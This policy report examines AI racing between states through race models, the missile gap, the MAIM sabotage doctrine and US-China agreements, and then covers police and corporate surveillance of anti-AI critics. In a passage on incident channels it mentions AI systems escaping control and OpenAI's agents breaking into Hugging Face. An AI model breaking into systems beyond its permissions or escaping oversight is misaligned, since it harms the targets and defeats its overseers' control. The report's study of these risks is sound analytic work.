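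## Threat perception and racing between states

Governments also react to fear of AI, and they can do far more damage than individual attackers. A government may fear the technology itself or what a rival would do with it. Fear of a rival leads to the security dilemma, which AI makes worse in one respect. An AI project that skips safety tests to stay ahead also endangers the country that runs it, whereas a missile mainly endangers the country it is aimed at. Two states that fear each other could therefore cause a disaster that neither wanted, without going to war.

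### How enmity makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

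A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety level just below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's level. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth *s* − *D* to the follower. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the follower values at *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*,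 or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, although nobody's technology has changed. A shorter lead also raises the chance of disaster.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
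|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 95% |

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team feels the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this derivation. The leader cuts precautions because the follower would take large risks to avoid losing, and the leader would have to cut them just as far even if it felt no hostility. A government that wants to run its own AI projects carefully therefore has a practical reason to care how frightened its rival is.

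These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, though in reality some precautions may save time by preventing accidents. The winner takes everything, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and everyone agrees on how dangerous each safety level is. The teams cannot sign treaties, inspect one another or sabotage one another. Armstrong and colleagues also assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice. Real teams might reach one gradually, by lowering their safety a little each time a rival did. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because it requires only that precautions slow a project down and that the follower would accept more danger if losing were worse.

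Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67 percent if everyone knows everything. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance rises to 80 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though few of these could have competed with the largest companies.

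Other models reach a different conclusion about knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to hold back. The results probably differ because rivals who can respond to each other over time can use information to check that the other side is also going slowly, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so trust would not help them.

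### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. By early 1960 they expected 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged belief in the gap by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

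A 1963 estimate in the U.S. State Department's records shows that the Soviets had deployed only four launchers for their first ICBM, all at one site. The United States was ahead. Satellite photographs showed no sign of a large Soviet force, and in February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters so. According to an internal CIA history (1975), an "information gap of major proportions" lay behind the dispute, and spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed it in late 1961.

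Kennedy sped up the Minuteman missile and Polaris submarine programmes in 1961, and he did not scale them back after the missile gap proved false. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. President Eisenhower had already started both programmes, so the country would have built many of these weapons anyway. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and brought the world close to nuclear war. By about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States, so the gap Americans had feared in 1960 had become real, after an American build-up that the false gap had helped to justify. The Soviets also had other reasons to build, including their retreat over Cuba, so nobody can say how many of their missiles were built in response to the American build-up.

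In its 1968 *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA admits that the estimates "grossly overestimated" the Soviet programme but denies that they caused the crisis. It blames the crisis on alarm over Soviet successes in 1957 and on public comparisons between what the Soviets might build and what the Americans had already planned. Such comparisons favour pessimistic conclusions, because they set a guess about a rival's future against one's own approved budget. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate.

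Institutional interest may also have influenced the estimates. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, from September 1961, records a dissent by the intelligence chief of the Air Force, which operated most American ICBMs. He believed the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. In October 1963 the agencies counted between 105 and 120 in service, plus 15 more that were probably ready at a test site.

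Fear can also outlast the evidence for it. American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. Yet a government that always assumed its rival was behind would sometimes be badly wrong. The CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, and the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

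States find it harder to compare AI programmes than to count missiles, because satellites can photograph data centres but cannot detect improved algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had developed at far lower cost than American rivals, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

### Evidence from experiments and war games

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, argued that talk of an AI race may be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Leaders who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety or treat cooperation as weakness, and their rivals may then do the same. The Cold War missile gap is an example of this, but their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure whether talk of an AI race has changed any government's decisions.

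A 2026 laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simplified race in which each player chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's risk-taking could spread to the other. Differences in players' appetite for risk could not explain the pattern. The study supports the most important part of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower's temptation to take risks. But players in a laboratory have far less to lose than countries do, and they don't have advisers, parliaments or allies to restrain them.

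In Intelligence Rising, a war game about the future of AI, teams usually play large technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies tended to fall into a race, and that they stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In some games, players disrupted the supply of computer chips, which slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

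These results are the observations of the people who designed and ran the games. A game that offers military action as an option, lasts a few hours and ends with the arrival of transformative AI probably produces more attacks than real politics would. It can show that reasonable people find a preventive attack tempting in that position, but not how likely an attack is.

Opinion polls are weak evidence of how people weigh racing against caution, because they seldom force a choice. Most respondents told Gallup they want the United States to lead in AI, and nearly half of those in Politico's poll supported a pause, but the same person may want both. An experiment could tell one random group of Americans that China is two years behind and another that it is two months ahead, then ask both how much safety testing they would give up. The difference between their answers would directly measure how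 much fear of a rival weakens demand for caution.

### What the two governments say

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were raising dangers that "won't happen", and added, "But whoever wins with AI wins." An Associated Press story in ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that he also worried about giving up the American lead over China and thought winning would help to deal with the risks. Racing makes sense if he is right that the winner will be able to manage the danger, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning doesn't remove the danger that the race created.

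At a summit in Washington later in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. It requires data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain an American licence before they supply advanced chips to their customers there. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that an alleged spying scandal involving the chip company Nvidia had strengthened members of Congress who want tighter controls. Three days after the rule was issued, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had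 "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". At the same summit China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also argues that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. He sees no conflict between the agreement and the competition. States can indeed agree to keep humans involved in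 military decisions while competing in other areas of AI. But Chinese officials may see the American lead that Bessent calls a defence as preparation for dominance.

Chinese official language has changed as well. On the day of the new chip rule, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce systems whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a forum post, cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view and does not call for a slowdown. Chinese companies are not slowing down. Zhipu, a leading one, wants its next model to train itself entirely.

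The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about.

Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. Trump was addressing different audiences in September and November, Bessent was describing a conversation that few people heard, and China's published record of the meeting contains little detail. The chip rule is stronger evidence, because it costs American companies sales and risks a dispute with friendly governments.

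These statements also bear on what safety advocates choose to emphasise. Warning that AI could give one country overwhelming power makes winning the race look more valuable, while warning that nobody knows how to control such a system makes winning look less valuable, because the winner might suffer the disaster too. Politicians can easily accept the first warning and dismiss the second, as Trump seems to have done in September. Mistrust between states can also extend to people within a country. Suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent has already led some of them to consider leaving the United States.

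### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) expect states to respond to a rival's lead in AI with force (Hendrycks et al., 2025). They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage such attempts.

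One argument is that a state with sole control of *superintelligence*, AI far better than humans at almost everything, could overpower all others and might even make their nuclear weapons useless, and that rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well. Advanced AI projects also depend on huge data centres and fragile supply chains. A powerful state could disrupt these repeatedly and on a large scale, unlike the anarchist cells that burn cables in Europe.

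Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying and moves through covert interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, so that a misunderstanding doesn't set off the higher steps, and to build data centres far from cities. They also recommend inspections and advise against fortifying data centres. As a precedent, they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because a state that feels safe from retaliation is more dangerous to others. A fortified AI project could frighten a rival in the same way.

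Hendrycks and colleagues also recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Leaders who think this way would keep racing even if they thought disaster was likely, because they would rather risk losing control of AI than lose to a rival, so Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect fear of the technology to be enough to restrain states. In the racing model, such leaders have an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out.

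### Objections to the sabotage plan

Threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI project may not deter that state from continuing. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also doubts that the threat is credible. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war, so the target may expect its rival to back down.

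Governments may also misjudge a rival's progress in AI and attack the wrong target or at the wrong time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. A country might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and provoke an attack, or it might make an algorithmic breakthrough that nobody notices. Spying to monitor a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its technology.

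False alarms would probably be common because real emergencies would be rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival is about to achieve superintelligence, and that analysts would detect this 90 percent of the time but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. A true alarm would then occur in 1.8 percent of years and a false one in 4.9 percent, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. The analysts of 1958 to 1960 raised a false alarm several years running, when no doctrine told the government to attack in response.

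Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike and decides to strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why nuclear weapons have been more stable. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if its prize is larger than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is its cost. If the chance of success is 10 percent, the damage 100 and the cost 1, the prize must exceed 910. Either side can therefore wait safely. Waiting is not safe when a rival is building superintelligence, because the rival dominates the state that waited if it succeeds, and the disaster reaches both if it loses control of the AI.

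Fear of domination may be enough to cause a preventive attack even if domination is technically out of reach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that before a country could overpower a nuclear state, it would have to limit the damage from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would be technically demanding. But foreign governments might still fear that the United States would use AI to destroy their country's independence. The paper proposes that the leading country show that it would not use AI this way.

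Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other even without a doctrine, but with less warning. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines, noting that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. David Abecassis worries that AI might improve itself within days, leaving no time to react, but they reply that it would take months or years according to most projections. They add that even a state determined to race would have to spend money protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to rivals.

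Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor information makes a race dangerous with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But a published doctrine may give armed forces a reason to prepare attacks earlier, and this creates a security dilemma because the target could not know whether the preparations were only for deterrence. The clearest red line they offer is fully automated AI research, which they say most leading companies are planning for. Zhipu's ambition for its next model comes close to it. If companies in the United States and China approach this line and neither government threatens sabotage, that will be evidence against the claim that states are naturally driven towards deterrence.

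Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. The attacks show that states are willing to destroy a dangerous technology abroad, but they are a poor example of stability, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

MAIM's critics also disagree about what should replace it. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival building AGI first. If that worked, the United States would fear a rival's success less, which in the racing model means lower enmity and more caution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM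 with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* and notes that both assume governments can spot dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, MAIM has no international ban to enforce, and each rival decides for itself when to attack.

### When shared fear produces agreement

Fear of AI can push states towards cooperation. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or go slowly. Finishing first is worth 100 to a state, tying is worth 60, and finishing second is worth 20. If either state races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each state's expected result depends on both states' choices.

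| Chance of disaster and choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, go slowly | 60 | 18 |
| 10%, race | 90 | 54 |
| 50%, go slowly | 60 | 10 |
| 50%, race | 50 | 30 |

If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and each gets a payoff of 54 instead of the 60 it would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND used that structure in a 2025 report on the race to human-level AI. A later RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China would end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring both more economic growth.

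If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, a state does best to go slowly when its rival does too, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races. An agreement to go slowly is then worth keeping only if each side trusts the other. So even when fear of the technology makes an agreement possible, fear of the rival makes it harder to reach. With these numbers, a state should go slowly if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If finishing second were worth nothing instead of 20, the state would have to be more than three-quarters sure.

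*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It argues that racing brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes the rival more likely to race too. The table leaves out this effect because it assumes each state chooses without seeing the other's move.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 left both American and Soviet leaders afraid of nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. That August they signed a treaty, together with Britain, that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on inspections. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences also let each side check compliance without trusting the other. Each used its own satellites,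 the technology that had earlier disproved the missile gap, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

These agreements had limits. Both countries went on testing underground and added thousands of warheads in the 1970s, and the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002. Fear was also not enough to secure compliance without a way to check it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but broke it with a secret programme that satellites could not easily detect.

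AI resembles nuclear weapons in that the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, so limits on them might be verifiable. It resembles biological weapons in that nobody could check an agreement about algorithms. Nor could anyone confirm from outside that a human took part in a military decision. The November agreement that Bessent described is therefore mostly a statement of intent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' doubts about whether the wider thaw will survive the new chip restrictions and an unfinished deal on tariffs.

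The September agreement on AI incidents requires less of both sides and may be more useful. It resembles the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow, which gave leaders a quick way to explain an accident but limited no weapons. If an escaped Chinese or American AI system broke into the other country's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A prompt message could prevent retaliation if the sender was willing to admit losing control and the receiver believed it.

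## How police and companies have responded

Governments also worry about opponents of AI at home. After an attack, police must try to prevent another, and companies must protect their staff. But if Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage are right, officials who treat AI's critics in general as suspects will convince some of them that lawful opposition is pointless.

### Police reports on "anti-tech extremism"

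In May 2026 *WIRED* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* notes that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" does not appear in the FBI's or the department's public reports on domestic extremism, so the category is probably new.

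Some of the documents deal with ordinary police work. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) reports that analysts in Northern Virginia warned that violent anti-government extremists had done early planning for attacks on data centres and other infrastructure. Other warnings are much vaguer. Analysts in Western Pennsylvania thought that foreign states, criminals or environmental extremists might target data centres. In New York, the police intelligence bureau thought that within five years AI could "fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest", a prediction general enough to apply to almost any issue that upsets many people.

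The New York analysts also drew attention to the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizians, although none of that group's alleged victims worked in AI. Several fusion centres tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. Putting such different cases in one category gives officers little help in deciding who might be dangerous.

The most detailed evidence of how police have responded is a December 2025 bulletin from the Philadelphia police's fusion centre, made public in Sledge and Biddle's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026). The centre's analysts judged that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres in the region. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) reports that the analysts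 had "medium confidence" in the threat and no specific information about any plan, though the newspaper could not independently verify the document. Some of the posts they had collected talked of burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives, while others were a Facebook meme and references to the war against machines in the *Dune* novels.

The analysts also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so the phrase covers lawful protest. An indicator is useful only if it is more common among attackers than among other people. Watching protests would probably not have identified the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, who attended none of PauseAI's events. The group's own moderators noticed his worrying messages.

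Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesperson, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the centre routinely analyses public information about many possible targets and does not mean to characterise protected speech as criminal. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and crimes. Later events also give the Philadelphia analysts some support, since somebody shot at Ron Gibson's home four months after they wrote and the explosion at the Mesa substation came six months after. Police who read posts about explosives and told nobody would deserve criticism if an attack followed.

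Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objects that police have treated lawful dissent as suspicious for decades. Sledge and Biddle recall that Pennsylvania's governor apologised in 2010 because state security officials had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Officers also file suspicious activity reports, which record behaviour that might be connected with terrorism or other crime. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, as saying that these reports are often about innocent behaviour and let officers "see what they want to see in the facts".

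A bulletin shows what analysts thought, and it is much harder to find out what officers did with it. But residents can see what happens at public meetings. According to Tom's Hardware, police arrested a person after they spoke a few seconds past the time limit at a hearing. An arrest like that probably does more than an unpublished bulletin to persuade neighbours that nobody wants to hear them.

### Treating opposition as a foreign plot

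In September 2025 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, a strategy against political violence that singles out groups with views it describes as "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". Melinda Haas writes in Techdirt that the memorandum is driving a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. The administration's counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 made violent left-wing extremism one of its three main priorities. Lubrano objects that anti-technology attackers also include eco-fascists and people with no known ties, so police who look mainly at the left will miss some of them.

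The memorandum also told agencies to enforce the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law under which people who do political work for a foreign government or organisation must register. Only months earlier, according to the law firm Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, the Justice Department had said it would limit criminal cases to conduct resembling espionage. In a letter released in June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the department to investigate whether a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was manipulating American opinion on data centres (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). Cotton accepted that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs. A July letter from Representative Gooden's office (2026) asked for a review of foreign money in AI advocacy.

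The suspicion has some basis. On the day of Cotton's letter, OpenAI reported that Chinese-linked influence operations were trying to create opposition to data centres, and that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts (The Washington Times, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in this finding because it depends on new data centres, but there is no particular reason to disbelieve it. However, these operations do not explain the opposition. Data Center Watch had already counted 142 local opposition groups by March 2025, and seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre near their homes.

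In September President Trump went much further than Cotton, describing in a post "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China (quoted in Klippenstein, 2026, *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*). That week the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The notice does not name any AI protest, and Klippenstein inferred the connection from its timing. The law applies only to people who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control, so agreeing with Beijing does not make someone a foreign agent. But few people who attend a planning meeting will have read the law, and a vague threat can deter them from taking part.

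Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. Companies and federal agencies could then exchange more information about American citizens, and Boguslaw's sources expect the main result to be more surveillance of critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published a case for the designation in August, argues that almost every other critical sector now depends on AI. The group also campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies, so it is unlikely to be motivated by a wish to spy on protesters. Congress could allow companies to share information about hacking and sabotage but not about lawful protest.

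Daniel Boguslaw also wrote the *WIRED* story on the police documents and the main report on Anthropic's monitoring. Much of the public evidence about surveillance of AI's critics therefore depends on what one journalist found and chose to emphasise, though that does not make his reporting wrong.

### Guards and watchlists

Companies disclose little about what they spend on guards. Publicly traded American companies must report large sums spent on executives' personal security, so the best figures come from older firms. Meta, which owns Facebook, reported spending about $27 million on Mark Zuckerberg's security in 2024, well before the attack on Altman's home. Zuckerberg was famous and widely disliked for reasons other than AI, so the figure is a poor measure of how much companies fear AI's opponents. OpenAI, which is privately owned, does not have to publish such figures. Anthropic went public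 in November 2026, so its filings may show what it spends.

There is more evidence about monitoring. In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to track activists and predict incidents. A job advert from the previous month was for someone to investigate threats including terrorism, crime and activism. Another, for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst* at Anthropic, describes monitoring social media and dark-web forums, assessing "persons-of-concern cases" for signs of escalation, and building relationships with police. The manager of Anthropic's security operations centre said in a podcast that, after learning a protest would start earlier than planned, his team took an executive to a hotel by another route. That seems harmless, since it did not stop anyone from protesting.

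Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment, but in July it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks concerning behaviour over time to catch escalation early. According to the newspaper, several people involved in incidents reported to police were already on Anthropic's list. This overlap is weak evidence that the list includes some of the right people, because the company decides both whom to track and which incidents to report, so the overlap would exist even if its judgement were poor.

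Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. People who protect public figures normally assess threats before an attack, and an AI company that did not do so after April 2026 would be careless. But the advert lists "activism", a lawful activity, as a threat, and people on a private list have no way to find out or object.

Anthropic can also learn about threats from its own product. In August *The San Francisco Standard* reported that the company had alerted police to a man who told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. Anthropic would not show police the messages, citing its own policy. Reporting a threat to a named person is reasonable, but the police cannot judge whether the threat is serious without seeing the messages. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic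 Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects that as companies become more hated, they will face more pressure to report too many people.

Rare threats are hard to find in ordinary conversation. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten are planning an attack. If software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Trained staff could read a thousand conversations and discard nearly all of them, so the software would still be useful. But sending police to a thousand homes would create many new grievances. Anthropic could answer some of the criticism by publishing how many people it reports each year and how many of them police charge.

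### Whether fear has made companies more secretive

During the scare of November 2025, OpenAI told staff to remove their badges when leaving the building and not to wear its logo. That was a sensible precaution for a few days, and it hid nothing the public needed to know. Data centre developers have often kept their plans secret, and many ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. They did this for commercial reasons long before anyone shot at a councillor's home, so it is not evidence of fear. Nobody appears to have measured whether attacks have led companies to publish less about their sites, staff or research.

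During the campaigns against animal research in Britain in the 1990s and 2000s, many universities and companies avoided discussing their experiments because they feared becoming targets. In 2014, after the threat had faded, 72 organisations signed an agreement to be more open, partly because polls had shown falling public support for the research. Similar secrecy about data centres could increase hostility, because residents cannot object at a hearing to a project they do not know about.

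### Studies of repression and violence

Political scientists use the word *repression* for everything from watching protesters to shooting them, which is one reason their findings conflict. In a 2009 study, Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte used a statistical model to estimate how the risk of a new attack changed after each of six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. The risk fell after only one, a large military operation in 1972 to retake districts that paramilitaries controlled. Overall, they found more evidence that the measures provoked attacks than that they deterred them.

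Research on Israel helps explain when harsh measures work. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor compared the places and dates of house demolitions with those of suicide attacks during the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2005. When the army destroyed the homes of people involved in attacks, the number of suicide attacks fell, though the effect faded. When it destroyed homes because of their location, regardless of what their owners had done, attacks rose. The drop in attacks does not make the first policy just, because it also punished relatives.

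Dugan and Erica Chenoweth collected records of Israeli government actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 and compared them month by month with later attacks. Repressive actions were either unrelated to later attacks or followed by increases, while conciliatory actions were generally followed by decreases. Some of this pattern could arise because governments may become conciliatory when they already expect less violence.

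James Piazza compared different kinds of repression across 149 countries between 1981 and 2006. Domestic terrorism was more common where governments closed off peaceful ways to dissent, while measures that mainly made terrorism harder or riskier had no clear effect. This fits Veilleux-Lepage's theory about closed channels and Turner's survey finding that anger went with support for violence mainly among people who felt ignored. But countries differ in many ways that a statistical model cannot adjust for.

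Jason Lyall's study of Chechnya suggests that indiscriminate force does not always backfire. Russian soldiers often shelled villages with little regard for what the villagers had done. Lyall matched shelled villages with similar ones that the Russians had spared, and found that insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24 percent relative to the others. Extreme force can suppress violence, at least for a while, but no democracy should accept the harm it does.

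All of these studies concern organised armed groups, and a few analysts reading social media posts in Philadelphia are not comparable to an army. The results are useful mainly because they distinguish acting against people who commit violence from acting against everyone who resembles them. They are no basis for predicting how many attacks, if any, monitoring AI's critics would cause.

Studies of surveillance are closer to the American case. After 2001 the New York police mapped and infiltrated Muslim neighbourhoods, and a senior officer testified in 2012 that the mapping unit had not produced a single lead in his years in charge. Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq interviewed 300 Muslim residents of the New York area in 2009. People who thought the police treated their community fairly were more willing to cooperate and to report possible threats. Each person was interviewed only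 once, so the link may exist because people already inclined to cooperate thought better of the police.

When Sam Kirchner allegedly turned violent, Stop AI told the police and warned the companies. Campaigners who believe their group is under investigation may hesitate to do the same.

### The case for firm enforcement

Arrests can end a campaign by individuals or small cells, as they did with Kaczynski and the Earth Liberation Front. Prompt arrests also protect democratic debate, because a councillor who expects gunfire after a vote cannot consider a data centre on its merits, and the residents who want it lose their say.

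Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence. Within hours, police arrested the man accused of attacking Altman's home, but the public still knows almost nothing about who shot at Gibson's. Solving that case would probably discourage imitators more than monitoring many budget meetings, without giving anyone reason to feel that lawful opposition had become a crime. Reading public posts that mention explosives is also defensible if analysts discard posts that turn out to be jokes and do not keep files on people for opposing a building.

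### Proposals for prevention

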